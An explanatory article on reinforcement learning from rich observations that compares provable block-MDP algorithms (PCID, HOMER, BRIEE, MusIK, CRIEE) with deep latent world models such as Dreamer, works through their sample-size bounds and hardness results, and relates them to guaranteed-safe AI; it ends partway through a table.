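# Provable rich-observation algorithms and deep latent world models: how wide the gap is and what it means for guaranteed-safe AI

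## Learning a compact state from images and other rich observations

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents, such as those that control robot arms or play video games, receive a stream of images with thousands of pixel values each, while the facts that matter for the next decision (where the arm is, which level the game has reached) would fit on one line. The agent's problem would be far easier if it could extract those facts from each image and predict how its actions change them. Two research traditions pursue this idea. One proves theorems about how much experience is enough, and the other trains large neural networks and measures how well the resulting agents perform.

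### A robot in a ten-room building

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, which most of the theory uses, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$, and then starts over. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value is its average total reward per episode.

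A simple example is a robot in a building of ten rooms, which are the states. The rooms form a chain, with doors to the next and previous rooms on walls that vary from room to room. The robot has four actions, one for each compass direction. Moving towards a wall without a door does nothing, and one time in ten the wheels slip and the robot stays put. Every episode starts in room 1 and lasts ten steps, enough for nine moves. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it is in room 10, at the charging dock, on the last step. The best policy always heads for the door to the next room. It needs nine moves without a slip, so its value is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. Each state also has a value at each step. Under the best policy, room 5 at step 5 has a value of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, while room 4 at step 5 has a value of 0 because the robot needs six more moves and has time for only five.

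If the robot could read a room number off the wall, it could learn by filling in a small table with one row for each room and step and one column for each action. But it has only a camera, and the image changes with the light, the angle and who is standing there. Researchers call such an input a rich observation because it has far more possible values than there are underlying states. The room, which the robot never observes directly, is the latent state.

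### Why an image cannot serve as a state

Treating each image as its own state fails in practice because the agent may never receive the same observation twice, as Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) note in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*. Each row in a table of states would then record only one visit, and the agent could not apply what it learned from one image to another.

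A cleverer table would not help either. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that for any learning algorithm there is an environment in which it needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

episodes. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall from the best value that the user will accept, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of ending up worse than that. Their hard environments resemble a search for one hidden switch. The agent waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, up to a limit, then walks down a branching tree to one of many end points and takes an action there. Nearly every choice leads to the rewarding state half of the time, and a single combination of moment, end point and action does so slightly more often. There are about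 $HSA$ combinations to try. Since the rewarding state pays out on a number of steps proportional to $H$, an edge of about $\varepsilon/H$ in probability is worth $\varepsilon$ in value, and detecting so small an edge takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries of each combination. Multiplying the two gives the bound.

The worst-case requirement in that formula is proportional to the number of states. Suppose the camera can deliver 100,000 distinguishable images in every room. Counting rooms gives $S = 10$ and counting images gives a million, so the requirement grows 100,000-fold although the building is the same. (A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has roughly $10^{29{,}600}$ possible values, so 100,000 is a low figure.) Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, named this dependence as a reason why practitioners had not adopted the provably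 efficient exploration methods for small MDPs. Avoiding it requires exploiting structure, such as the fact that all images of room 3 are interchangeable for the purpose of reaching the dock.

### Decoders and the block MDP

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, gave this structure its name, the block Markov decision process, or block MDP. It has a finite set of latent states, which change according to ordinary transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$. In each latent state $s$ the environment draws the image $x$ that the agent receives from an emission distribution $q(x \mid s)$. The defining assumption is decodability, which means that no image can come from two different latent states:

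$$\operatorname{supp} q(\cdot \mid s) \cap \operatorname{supp} q(\cdot \mid s') = \emptyset \quad \text{whenever } s \neq s',$$

where the support, supp, is the set of images that a state can emit. The images fall into separate blocks, one for each room, and so there is a function $\phi_*$ that takes any image to the room it came from. That function is the decoder. The word is a trap for anyone who moves between the two literatures, since deep-learning papers often use "decoder" for the reverse operation of redrawing the image from the compact state, and "encoder" for the step from image to state.

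Decodability is a restrictive assumption that fails if two rooms have identical bare walls, or if a power cut leaves the rooms dark. The robot would then have to remember how it got where it is, and the problem would become a partially observable MDP, which is much harder in general. Krishnamurthy and colleagues considered the assumption natural for navigation, where a camera image often identifies the position, and for video games, where the pixels suffice to recover the game's memory state. But one frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is moving, so the observation has to include several frames. When decodability holds, the current image contains all the relevant information, so the image and action together fix the probabilities of everything that follows. The only difficulties are that there are many possible images and that the agent does not know $\phi_*$.

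The agent looks for $\phi_*$ in a set of candidate functions $\Phi$ that its designer chooses in advance, such as all the functions a certain neural network can compute. Realizability is the assumption that $\Phi$ contains the true decoder. For example, a set of decoders that use only wall colour satisfies it if every room in a building is a different colour, but not if two rooms share a colour. The theorems' bounds depend on the logarithm of the size of $\Phi$, which is only about 14 for a million candidates. The logarithm can be much larger for deep networks. By the crudest count, a network with a million 32-bit weights can compute up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million.

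Sample complexity is the number of episodes that suffices to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. In *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) aim for a sample complexity that is a polynomial in $H$, $S$, $A$ and $\log|\Phi|$, multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$, with no explicit dependence on the number of possible images.

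### A decoder needs exploration, and exploration needs a decoder

Finding the decoder would be routine supervised learning if the agent had images labelled with room numbers, but it has to gather unlabelled images itself. Misra and colleagues describe learning a decoder as "intrinsically coupled with exploration", and the ten-room example shows why. A robot that picks directions at random makes nine correct moves in a row with probability $(0.9/4)^9$, about once in 680,000 episodes, and it seldom gets beyond the fifth room. Its early data therefore consist of images from the rooms near the start. Many candidate decoders fit those images equally well but disagree about rooms 8 and 9, which the data do not contain. If the agent settles on a decoder that mistakes room 8 for room 2, its policy will head for the wrong wall in room 8.

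Exploration in turn depends on telling the rooms apart. To get from room 5 to room 6 reliably, the robot needs a rule such as "in room 5, go north", which it can use only if it can tell when it is in room 5. A fixed list of the nine onward directions would reach the dock as often as the best policy, since both need nine moves without a slip, but a robot that cannot tell the rooms apart would have to find that list among more than a quarter of a million. For rooms that are still within reach after a slip, a list is also the worse policy. A robot that recognises its room can repeat a failed move, and so can be in room 9 at the last step about 77% of the time, whereas a robot that follows a list is out of step with it after one slip.

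Having data from everywhere is called coverage. Mhammedi and colleagues define it precisely using a set of policies called a policy cover. For each latent state that some policy can reach with at least a small probability $\varepsilon$, the cover contains a policy that reaches it with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest probability that any policy achieves. For $\alpha = 1/2$, a cover of the building must include a policy that puts the agent in room 10 at the last step in at least 19% of episodes, half of the best possible 39%. Once the agent has a cover, it can run each policy in turn, collect images and rewards from every room, and optimise any reward that its designer specifies.

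Coverage matters just as much when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) measures coverage by dividing how often the best policy visits each situation by how often that situation appears in the data, then taking the largest ratio. For room 10, data from random wandering give a ratio of $4^9$, or 262,144. If the data never include a situation that the best policy visits, the ratio is infinite, and more data of the same kind cannot make it finite.

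The natural remedy is to alternate between learning to decode states and learning to reach them. The agent learns a decoder for the states it can reach at the second step, uses it to build policies that reach them reliably, collects images one step further on, learns to decode those, and continues to the end of the episode. Errors can multiply across steps. If each of nine stages reached the next room only half as often as it should, the agent would reach the last room at 1/512 of the proper rate. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) identify this compounding as the central statistical difficulty, and observe that earlier work controlled it through strong assumptions about the latent states, such as there being only a few.

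### Latent world models

A decoder identifies the room from an image, but to plan ahead the agent must also know where its actions lead. A latent world model combines an encoder, which maps observations to a compact internal state, with a learned rule for how that state changes under actions, and usually a predictor of rewards. Starting from one real image, the agent can apply the rule repeatedly to try out action sequences without moving, which practitioners call imagination. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes these models from observation-space models, which predict the next image itself.

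The encoder of a deep world model differs from the theorists' decoder in both its input and its output. It often takes the whole history of observations and actions as input, which lets the model handle rooms that look identical. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a design in which a recurrent state carries that history from step to step, and the model samples the next latent state at random so that it can represent several possible futures. The encoder typically outputs a vector of learned numbers, and Zhu's formulation does not assume a one-to-one match between those vectors and the true states. The definition allows two photographs of room 3 to get quite different vectors, and photographs of rooms 3 and 7 to get nearly the same one.

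### Guarantees and scores

A guarantee in this field states that, under given assumptions and after a given number of episodes, the algorithm returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. Theorists call such an algorithm probably approximately correct, or PAC. For the robot, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a learning run of $N$ episodes has at least a 99% chance of returning a policy that reaches the dock at least 34% of the time, against 39% for the best policy. The number of episodes grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks, because the formula contains only $\log(1/\delta)$, and going from 1% to 0.01% doubles that factor. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the episodes by four. Neither $\varepsilon$ nor $\delta$ limits the damage in a single episode. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best may still occasionally drive the robot down the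 stairs if the reward does not penalise it.

Such a statement covers every building that meets the assumptions, including buildings nobody has tried, but users can rely on it only if they know the assumptions hold. Steier calls realizability a strong assumption and warns that applying bounds for linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence. A bound can also be true but useless if $N$ exceeds the number of episodes anyone could run.

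*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which presents the third version of the Dreamer agent, reports strong benchmark scores on more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. It also reports the first collection of diamonds in Minecraft by an agent that learned from scratch. These environments are much richer than ten rooms, and the results don't depend on any assumption about decodability. Repeated tests of a finished policy in one building can support a statistical claim about that policy in that building, often a tighter one than any learning theorem offers. If the building changes, those tests no longer support the claim. A high score also doesn't show that the agent's internal model is accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that, across three latent world models on control tasks, high reward did not imply faithful latent dynamics,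 particularly when the models learned from pixels.

In 2016, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the first sample-size bound that does not depend on the number of possible observations, for environments with deterministic latent transitions. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) extended the result to a much wider class of problems. In 2019, Du and colleagues and Misra and colleagues introduced algorithms that learn the decoder explicitly and can be implemented. Most later work refines the sample-size bounds or weakens the assumptions. Learning in block MDPs is typically computationally intractable in the worst case, so theorists measure computing time relative to an oracle, a supervised-learning subroutine that they assume is available. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes this relative computing time as precisely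 understood.

The practical tradition has roots in control engineering, where engineers have long fitted models of a system and used them to plan. Its best-known deep-learning systems, the first Dreamer and DeepMind's MuZero, both appeared in 2019. In the usual scheme, as the survey *World Models* (2026) describes it for the Dreamer family, the agent fits a latent model to real experience and then trains its policy on trajectories imagined inside that model, so the policy depends heavily on the quality of the representation. Researchers in this tradition judge a method chiefly by its scores and by how much experience it needs to reach them.

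*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI as a family of proposals in which a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The guarantee applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If the model's encoder maps some images of room 7 to the state for room 3, a certificate that the robot never enters room 7 is worthless. When the model is learned, the guarantee therefore requires a proven bound on the model's errors, which a benchmark score does not provide.

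## Algorithms with proofs and the sample sizes they promise

Between 2019 and 2023, theorists published four algorithms that alternate between learning to decode states and learning to reach them, each with a proven bound on the number of episodes it needs. All four assume a block MDP and a set of candidate functions that contains the correct one. They differ mainly in the supervised-learning problem that trains the decoder, and each after the first removed a weakness of an earlier one. *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fifth algorithm, CRIEE, which extends the approach to latent states that vary continuously, such as positions.

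### PCID, HOMER and BRIEE

PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding), the algorithm of Du and colleagues, identifies a room by how the robot got there. Once PCID can decode the images at one step, it runs a randomly chosen exploration policy up to that step, takes a random action, and records the decoded room, the action and the next image. It then trains a regression model to predict the room and action from the next image. With enough data, the model outputs a probability for each room and action that could have come just before, and these probabilities are the same for every image of a given room. PCID can therefore group the images by room by clustering their probabilities. From the grouped data, it estimates the transition probabilities and computes a policy for reaching each room at the next step.

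The clustering works only if the lists of any two rooms differ by at least a margin $\gamma$, an assumption called separability. Separability fails if a door in room 4 opens at random into room 5a or room 5b. Both rooms then have the same history, so PCID merges them, even if the way onward is north in one and south in the other.

HOMER, the algorithm of Misra and colleagues, does not need separability. Any policy that maximises the chance of reaching 5a also maximises the chance of reaching 5b, so for the purpose of getting there the two can share a label. HOMER learns its labels by training a classifier to tell real transitions from imposters, in which the next image comes from a different episode. The best possible classifier outputs

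$$\frac{T(s' \mid s, a)}{T(s' \mid s, a) + \rho(s')},$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the frequency of the next state $s'$ in the data. The classifier has to compress the next image into one of a limited number of labels. With enough data, two images get the same label only if the ratio $T/\rho$ is the same for both, whatever state and action came before, and any policy that is good at reaching one is then equally good at reaching the other. HOMER sets up an artificial reward for arriving at each label and finds a policy for each. These policies take the image itself as input, so they can still act differently in 5a and 5b on the way to later rooms.

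Both algorithms require reachability, meaning that for every latent state, some policy reaches it with probability at least $\eta_{\min}$. HOMER's bound contains the factor $1/\eta_{\min}^3$. If the building has a cupboard that even the best policy reaches in only one episode in a thousand, that factor is a billion.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement with an algorithm called BRIEE. In a block MDP, the expected value of any function of the next image depends only on the current room and action. BRIEE therefore searches for a function whose expected value it cannot predict from the current decoder's labels, refits the decoder to predict that function and all those found earlier, and repeats until the search finds nothing new. It then counts how many times, $N$, each decoded room and action have occurred together, and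 adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. A policy that maximises reward plus bonus goes to rarely tried rooms. Theorists call this optimism, because the agent treats what it has not tried as if it were good.

BRIEE's bound on the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the tolerated shortfall $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by sixteen. Two older algorithms achieve $1/\varepsilon^2$ without assuming reachability. However, OLIVE (Jiang et al., 2016) is computationally intractable even when the agent observes the states directly, and Rep-UCB needs a model of how each latent state generates its images, which can be far more complicated than a decoder.

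### MusIK: learning a decoder by guessing earlier actions

In 2023, Mhammedi and colleagues combined the advantages of these methods in MusIK (Multi-step Inverse Kinematics), an algorithm that uses only ordinary supervised learning, needs no reachability assumption, and has a sample-size bound that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. It trains the decoder to predict the action that the robot took at step $t$ from an image at that step and another from a later step $h$.

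The robot chooses that action uniformly at random and then follows a fixed policy until step $h$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it took action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid s_t, s_h) = \frac{P(s_h \mid s_t, a)}{\sum_{a'} P(s_h \mid s_t, a')}.$$

The numerator is the chance that action $a$ leads from $s_t$ to $s_h$, and the denominator is the same for all actions. So the action that the robot most probably took is also the best action for reaching $s_h$.

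Suppose the robot is in room 5 and the destination is room 6 two steps later. After a random first action, the robot follows a sensible policy. In room 5 it heads for the onward door, and in room 6 it drives at a blank wall to stay put. If the first action is towards the onward door, the robot ends in room 6 with probability 0.99, since it can try again if its wheels slip. If it first drives at one of the two blank walls, the probability is 0.90. If it first heads back towards room 4, the probability is 0.09, because it can reach room 6 in time only if its wheels slip on that first action. An ideal guesser that sees an image of room 5 and a later image of room 6 divides each of these probabilities by their sum over the four actions, 2.88, to infer the first action. It gives the onward door a probability of 34.4%, each blank wall 31.3% and the door back 3.1%. The order is the same as before,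 but the best action leads by only three percentage points, and there must be enough training data to detect that lead.

The task can be used to learn the decoder because the best prediction depends on the two images only through their rooms. MusIK searches for the decoder $\phi$ and the probability table $f$ that together maximize the likelihood of the recorded actions, where $f$ receives only the labels $\phi(x_t)$ and $\phi(x_h)$. The true decoder's labels keep all the information needed for the best prediction. If a decoder gives rooms 5 and 6 the same label, $f$ must make the same prediction for both, which lowers the likelihood because their onward doors are on different walls.

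The number of steps between the two images matters. For example, a hall might lead east or west into two wings with identical layouts, only one of which has a dock. A decoder that predicts the last action from two successive images inside a wing can give matching rooms in the two wings the same label and still be right every time, but its labels are useless for finding the dock. If it must instead predict which way the robot turned in the hall from an image several rooms later, it is right only half of the time. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that one-step prediction, which many practical systems use, can merge states with different dynamics in this way.

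MusIK builds its policies one step of the episode at a time. When it comes to step $h$, it already has a policy cover for every earlier step. It then works backwards from $t = h-1$ to $t = 1$, and at each $t$ it does the following:

1. It runs a policy drawn at random from the cover for step $t$, so that the robot arrives in many different rooms.
2. It takes a random action.
3. It draws one of the partial policies that it has just built for the steps from $t+1$ to $h-1$, and follows it.
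4. It records the image at step $t$, the action, the number of the partial policy and the image at step $h$.
5. After many episodes of this, it trains $\phi$ and $f$ to predict both the action and the number of the partial policy from the two images.
6. For each destination label $i$, it defines a new partial policy. At step $t$ the robot takes the action that $f$ rates as most likely, given the current image and destination $i$, and then follows the partial policy that $f$ rates as most likely along with it.

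When the loop reaches $t = 1$, MusIK has one complete policy for each latent state at step $h$, and it moves on to step $h+1$. For a horizon of 100, the full run involves 4,950 training problems, each with its own data.

MusIK predicts the number of the partial policy as well as the action because the labels are arbitrary. The decoder trained for one value of $t$ may label the docking room 3, and the decoder trained for the next may label it 7. Predicting the number links each destination to the right continuation. As a result, what the robot does at a later step can depend on images it saw earlier. A general policy of that kind would need a table with around $S^H$ entries, but MusIK's policies need only one decoder and one predictor per step.

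Extending the policies for step $h-1$ by one more action would take less work. Misra and colleagues show that this can fail because the best way to reach a state may begin with an action that is not the best one for reaching any of the states along the way.

### Why MusIK needs no exploration bonus

An exploration bonus sends an agent to places it has rarely visited. MusIK doesn't need one because it has a policy for reaching each latent state it can find and chooses among those policies with equal probability when it collects data. The hard part is proving that this still works over a long episode, where the losses at successive steps could multiply.

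Mhammedi and colleagues avoid the multiplication by comparing each new policy with the best policy for the same destination. The proof starts from that best policy and replaces its decisions with learned ones, one step at a time, from the last to the first. For any destination that some policy reaches with probability at least $\epsilon'$, each replacement lowers the probability of arrival by at most $\epsilon'/2H$, given enough data. These losses add up instead of multiplying, so together they lower it by at most $\epsilon'/2$, which is no more than half of the best possible value. Because the earlier covers are only half as good as they could be, a mistake that looks rare in the training data could be up to twice as common under the best policy. MusIK therefore needs more data, but the shortfall does not carry over into the new policies.

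MusIK may learn nothing reliable about states that are almost impossible to reach. HOMER's reachability assumption rules such states out. The proof for MusIK instead compares the learned policies with hypothetical ones that end the episode whenever they enter a state that no policy reaches with probability $\epsilon'$ or more. Ending those episodes lowers the probability of reaching any other state by at most $S\epsilon'$. With $\epsilon' = \varepsilon/2S$, the loss is at most $\varepsilon/2$, which is at most half of the best possible probability for any state that some policy reaches with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The learned policies lose at most half of what remains. The theorem therefore guarantees that, for every such state, the cover contains a policy that reaches it at least a quarter as often as the best policy does. It guarantees nothing for states that no policy reaches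 with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

MusIK can then optimise a reward, provided it depends only on the latent state and the action. It works backwards from the last step, fitting a value estimate at each step to data from the cover. For the final policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the cover must be accurate to a threshold of $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$.

### What each theorem promises and assumes

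The table below gives the bounds without constants and logarithmic factors. $M$ is the largest number of latent states at any one step, $S$ is the total over all steps, $L$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, and $\eta$ means $\eta_{\min}$. The rows for HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK follow Mhammedi and colleagues' comparison, and the PCID row comes from Du and colleagues' theorem. For CRIEE, $d$ is the combined dimension of the latent state and action.

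| Algorithm | Episodes that suffice | What the learner obtains |
|---|---|---|
| PCID (2019) | $\dfrac{M^4A^4H^2L}{\varepsilon\,\eta^3\gamma^2} + \dfrac{M^2AH^3}{\eta\,\varepsilon^2}$, for small enough $\varepsilon$ | a policy cover |
| HOMER (2019) | $\dfrac{AHS^6(S^2A^3 + L)}{\min(\varepsilon^2, \eta^3)}$ | a policy cover and a near-optimal policy |
| BRIEE (2022) | $\dfrac{A^{14}H^9M^8L}{\varepsilon^4}$ | a near-optimal policy |
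| MusIK (2023) | $\dfrac{A^2H^4S^{10}(AS^3 + L)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | a policy cover |
| CRIEE (2024) | $\dfrac{H^{O(d^2)}L}{\varepsilon^{O(d^2)}}$ | a near-optimal policy |

The comparison leaves out terms in HOMER's published theorem that grow as $H^3$ and $H^4$, and $\varepsilon$ appears in only one of the theorem's terms. MusIK's entry counts only the samples needed to learn the policy cover. Getting a near-optimal policy requires the finer threshold $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, which multiplies the bound by about $S^2H^4$, to the order of $A^2H^8S^{12}(AS^3+L)/\varepsilon^2$.

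The next table lists the assumptions, including the training problem that serves as each algorithm's oracle.

| Algorithm | Latent states | Decodability | The candidate functions must contain | Reachability | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCID | finite, separable, fixed start | yes | a function for every way of assigning vectors to latent states | yes | least-squares regression |
| HOMER | finite | yes | the ideal classifier of transitions, and the best policy for each artificial reward | yes | least-squares regression and one-step policy optimisation |
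| BRIEE | finite | yes | the true decoder | no | min-max feature learning |
| MusIK | finite | yes | the true decoder | no | maximum-likelihood prediction of actions |
| CRIEE | continuous, with smooth dynamics | yes | the true decoder | no | min-max-min regression |

HOMER requires that, for any way the agent might act later in the episode, the set of candidate policies contains one that picks the best current action for every image. MusIK and BRIEE require only that the set of candidate decoders contains the true one, because they construct their policies from decoders.

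The problems in the right-hand column matter as much in practice as the episode counts, because nobody can guarantee that training a neural network will find the best solution to any of them. MusIK's problem is at least a standard one, prediction with a log loss, which practitioners routinely solve approximately by gradient descent. BRIEE requires an adversarial search, in which one function is trained to expose the decoder's mistakes, and such training is more delicate.

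### Putting a combination lock into the bounds

Researchers usually test these algorithms on a combination lock with three latent states at each step, two good and one bad. In each good state, one of ten actions leads to either of the next step's good states with equal probability. The other nine lead to the bad state, which the agent cannot leave. An agent that avoids the bad state through the end of a 100-step episode earns a reward of 1, so one that acts at random earns it about once in $10^{100}$ episodes. Mhammedi and colleagues note that the usual version is not quite a block MDP, because noise in the observations can make two states look alike. The calculation below ignores this.

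PCID's theorem does not apply to this lock. The two good states at each step have the same possible histories, so the separability margin $\gamma$ is zero.

BRIEE's theorem counts the latent states per step, so $M = 3$. With $A = 10$, $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$10^{14} \times 100^9 \times 3^8 \times 10^4 \approx 7 \times 10^{39}$$

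episodes. At a billion episodes per second, that would take more than ten trillion times the age of the universe.

MusIK's theorem counts the latent states of all steps together, so $S = 300$, and the term $AS^3$ is 270 million. The cover alone costs

$$10^2 \times 100^4 \times 300^{10} \times (2.7 \times 10^8) \times 10^2 \approx 2 \times 10^{45}$$

episodes, and a near-optimal policy costs about $10^{58}$. If it were legitimate to use 3 in place of 300, which the theorem as stated does not allow, the two figures would fall to about $2 \times 10^{19}$ and $10^{28}$. Much of MusIK's apparent disadvantage against BRIEE therefore comes from the way the proof counts states.

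HOMER's older published bound is smaller than either of these. On this lock, some policy reaches each good state half of the time, so $\eta_{\min} = 1/2$ and the dependence on $\eta_{\min}$ adds little to the bound. With 300 abstract states, it is about $5 \times 10^{26}$. The later algorithms cover environments for which HOMER has no guarantee, but their bounds are much larger on this lock, which HOMER could already handle.

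These figures are upper bounds, not predictions of how many episodes an algorithm will use. HOMER and BRIEE have solved the lock at this horizon, in experiments that a later section describes. The proofs add up the worst outcome at every step and for every state, even where no single environment could produce them all. Mhammedi and colleagues call their bound's dependence on $S$, $A$ and $H$ loose and leave open whether an efficient algorithm could improve it.

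The theorems do establish how the difficulty grows. Doubling the length of the lock multiplies BRIEE's bound by 512. It multiplies MusIK's bound for a near-optimal policy by about eight million, since the total number of states doubles too. For random search the factor is $10^{100}$. The theorems prove that the lock is not inherently difficult, but nobody could use them to decide when to stop training.

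### Continuous latent states

Most physical quantities, such as the position of a robot on a floor, do not come in a finite list. Song and colleagues let the latent state be a point in a space with a distance $D$, and keep decodability and the assumption that the candidate set contains the true decoder. In place of finiteness they assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning that nearby states and actions have similar consequences:

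$$\lVert P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s',a') \rVert_{\mathrm{TV}} \le D\big((s,a),(s',a')\big),$$

and likewise for rewards. The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

This assumption is demanding because it requires noise. If a robot moves with perfect precision, two starting points a millimetre apart lead to two different end points, and the total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1, however close together they are. Random error in the movement makes the distributions of end points overlap. If that error is 1 cm, shifting the start by 1 mm changes the distribution by about 0.04, or 40 per metre. Satisfying the inequality then requires scaling distances up by a factor of 40, so a grid over the floor needs 40 times as many cells in each direction. Song and colleagues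 left open whether a weaker condition, based on how far probability has to move instead of how much the distributions overlap, would be enough. Smooth dynamics without noise can satisfy that condition.

The training tasks of HOMER and MusIK do not carry over directly to this setting, because their ideal answers are ratios of probabilities, which can change sharply when the dynamics barely change. Suppose that in one spot action 1 reaches some destination with probability 0.002 and action 2 never does, while 0.002 units away the probabilities are swapped. If the robot reaches that destination, the ideal guess about which action it took is action 1 with certainty in the first spot and action 2 with certainty in the second. The learner would have to search a set of functions that includes such jumps, and learning from a set that large takes too much data.

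CRIEE therefore starts from BRIEE's objective and adds a restriction. It looks for a decoder $\phi$ that solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{f}\ \min_{g\ \text{Lipschitz}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(\phi(x),a) - \mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid x,a]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $f$ is a test function of the next image $x'$, and $g$ predicts its average from the decoded state and the action. The decoder is good if every test function in a chosen set has an accurate predictor that changes only gradually with the decoded state. The decoded states then have to reflect the real geometry. If a decoder placed the two ends of a corridor side by side, $g$ would have to change abruptly between them. Each data point contains a single next image, not the average over all possible ones, so the training loss also includes the randomness of that image. CRIEE removes this contribution by subtracting the lowest loss that any candidate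 decoder achieves on the same test function.

Once it has a decoder, CRIEE divides the decoded space into small cells, counts its visits to each, and adds an exploration bonus for cells with low counts. It then plans, collects more data and retrains the decoder. The sample size grows exponentially with the dimension $d$ because the agent needs data from all the cells that matter, and covering the space takes about $(2/\eta)^d$ cells of size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, that is 400 cells for two dimensions, 8,000 for three and 64 million for six. Treating each cell as a single state causes an error at every step, so a longer horizon or a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires smaller cells.

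Song and colleagues give explicit exponents for a second algorithm, a variant of an existing method called GOLF, which needs less data than CRIEE but is too slow to run. If the latent state has $d_S$ dimensions and the action has $d_A$, it suffices to have a number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{H^{\,2(d_S+d_A)+d_A+3}}{\varepsilon^{\,2(d_S+d_A)+d_A+2}}.$$

For a robot that has a position on a floor and chooses a velocity, $d_S = d_A = 2$. With $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $10^{13} \times 10^{12} = 10^{25}$ episodes. Adding the robot's heading as a third latent dimension raises both exponents by two and makes the bound 10,000 times as large. In the theorem for the decoder alone, the amount of data needed also grows with dimension. The decoder's mean squared error shrinks as $N^{-1/(d+1)}$ with $N$ samples, where $d = d_S + d_A$. Halving the error takes 32 times as much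 data for the robot on the floor. It takes about four million times as much for an arm with seven joints, whose state is seven angles and seven speeds and whose action is seven torques.

Even if the agent could observe the latent state directly, the lowest possible exponent on $1/\varepsilon$ under this kind of smoothness would be $d + 2$, which is 6 for the robot on the floor and 23 for the arm. In the existing proofs, decoding the state from images raises these exponents to 12 and 51, and it is not known whether any method could avoid that increase.

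## Problems that theory shows to be hard

The large factors in those bounds might come from loose proofs, and a better algorithm might avoid them. For some problems, though, theorists have proved that every algorithm needs a great deal of data or computing time. Amortila and colleagues proved that most of the classes of latent problems theorists have studied lack a property they call statistical modularity. A class has this property if the number of episodes needed with images is at most a polynomial in the number needed with visible latent states and the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders. Without it, an engineer can't assume that adding a learned decoder to a method that works with visible latent states will require only modestly more episodes.

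### A thousand trees and an unknown shift

Their counterexample consists of $N$ binary trees with $N$ leaves each. For $N = 1024$, we can number the trees, and the leaves of each tree, from 0 to 1,023. Every episode starts at the root of a randomly chosen tree. The agent goes left or right at each of ten forks, so it can reach any leaf. It earns a reward of 1 if the leaf's number equals the tree's number, and 0 otherwise. The agent knows all of these rules in advance, so if it can see the number of its tree, it can earn the reward in every episode without any learning.

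Now suppose the agent instead sees a label equal to the tree's number plus a fixed shift, starting again from 0 after 1,023. Each of the 1,024 possible shifts gives a candidate decoder, and only one is correct. If the label is 700 and the agent goes to leaf 300, it wins only if the shift is 400. If it earns nothing, it has ruled out one shift and has no reason to prefer any of the others. Nothing else in the data helps, because every label appears equally often whatever the shift, and the forks look the same in every tree. The agent has to try the shifts one by one, which takes about 512 episodes on average.

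The general theorem gives a lower bound proportional to $N/\log N$, which in this example is about 150 times an unspecified constant. The logarithm of the number of decoders is only 6.9. Squaring the number of decoders, to about a million, doubles that logarithm and the episode length (to twenty steps), but increases the average search to more than 500,000 episodes.

This does not contradict the guarantees for MusIK and the other block MDP algorithms, because their bounds grow polynomially with the number of latent states, and the 1,024 trees have more than a million leaves. The example matters for problems with too many states to visit, where a designer has to rely on other knowledge. Here, even complete knowledge of the latent dynamics is not enough. The difficulty depends on the random start, since if every episode began in the same known tree, one fixed list of turns would win every time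 and the agent would not need a decoder.

### Which kinds of structure survive rich observations

Amortila and colleagues examined whether each standard assumption about latent problems still keeps the number of episodes needed low when the agent sees images. The table gives their main findings.

| Assumption about the latent problem | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few latent states | yes | Block MDP algorithms such as MusIK apply |
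| One decision per episode | yes | The agent can predict rewards directly from images |
| Low-rank transitions, whose probabilities are products of short vectors | yes | Transitions between images have the same form, with vectors of the same length |
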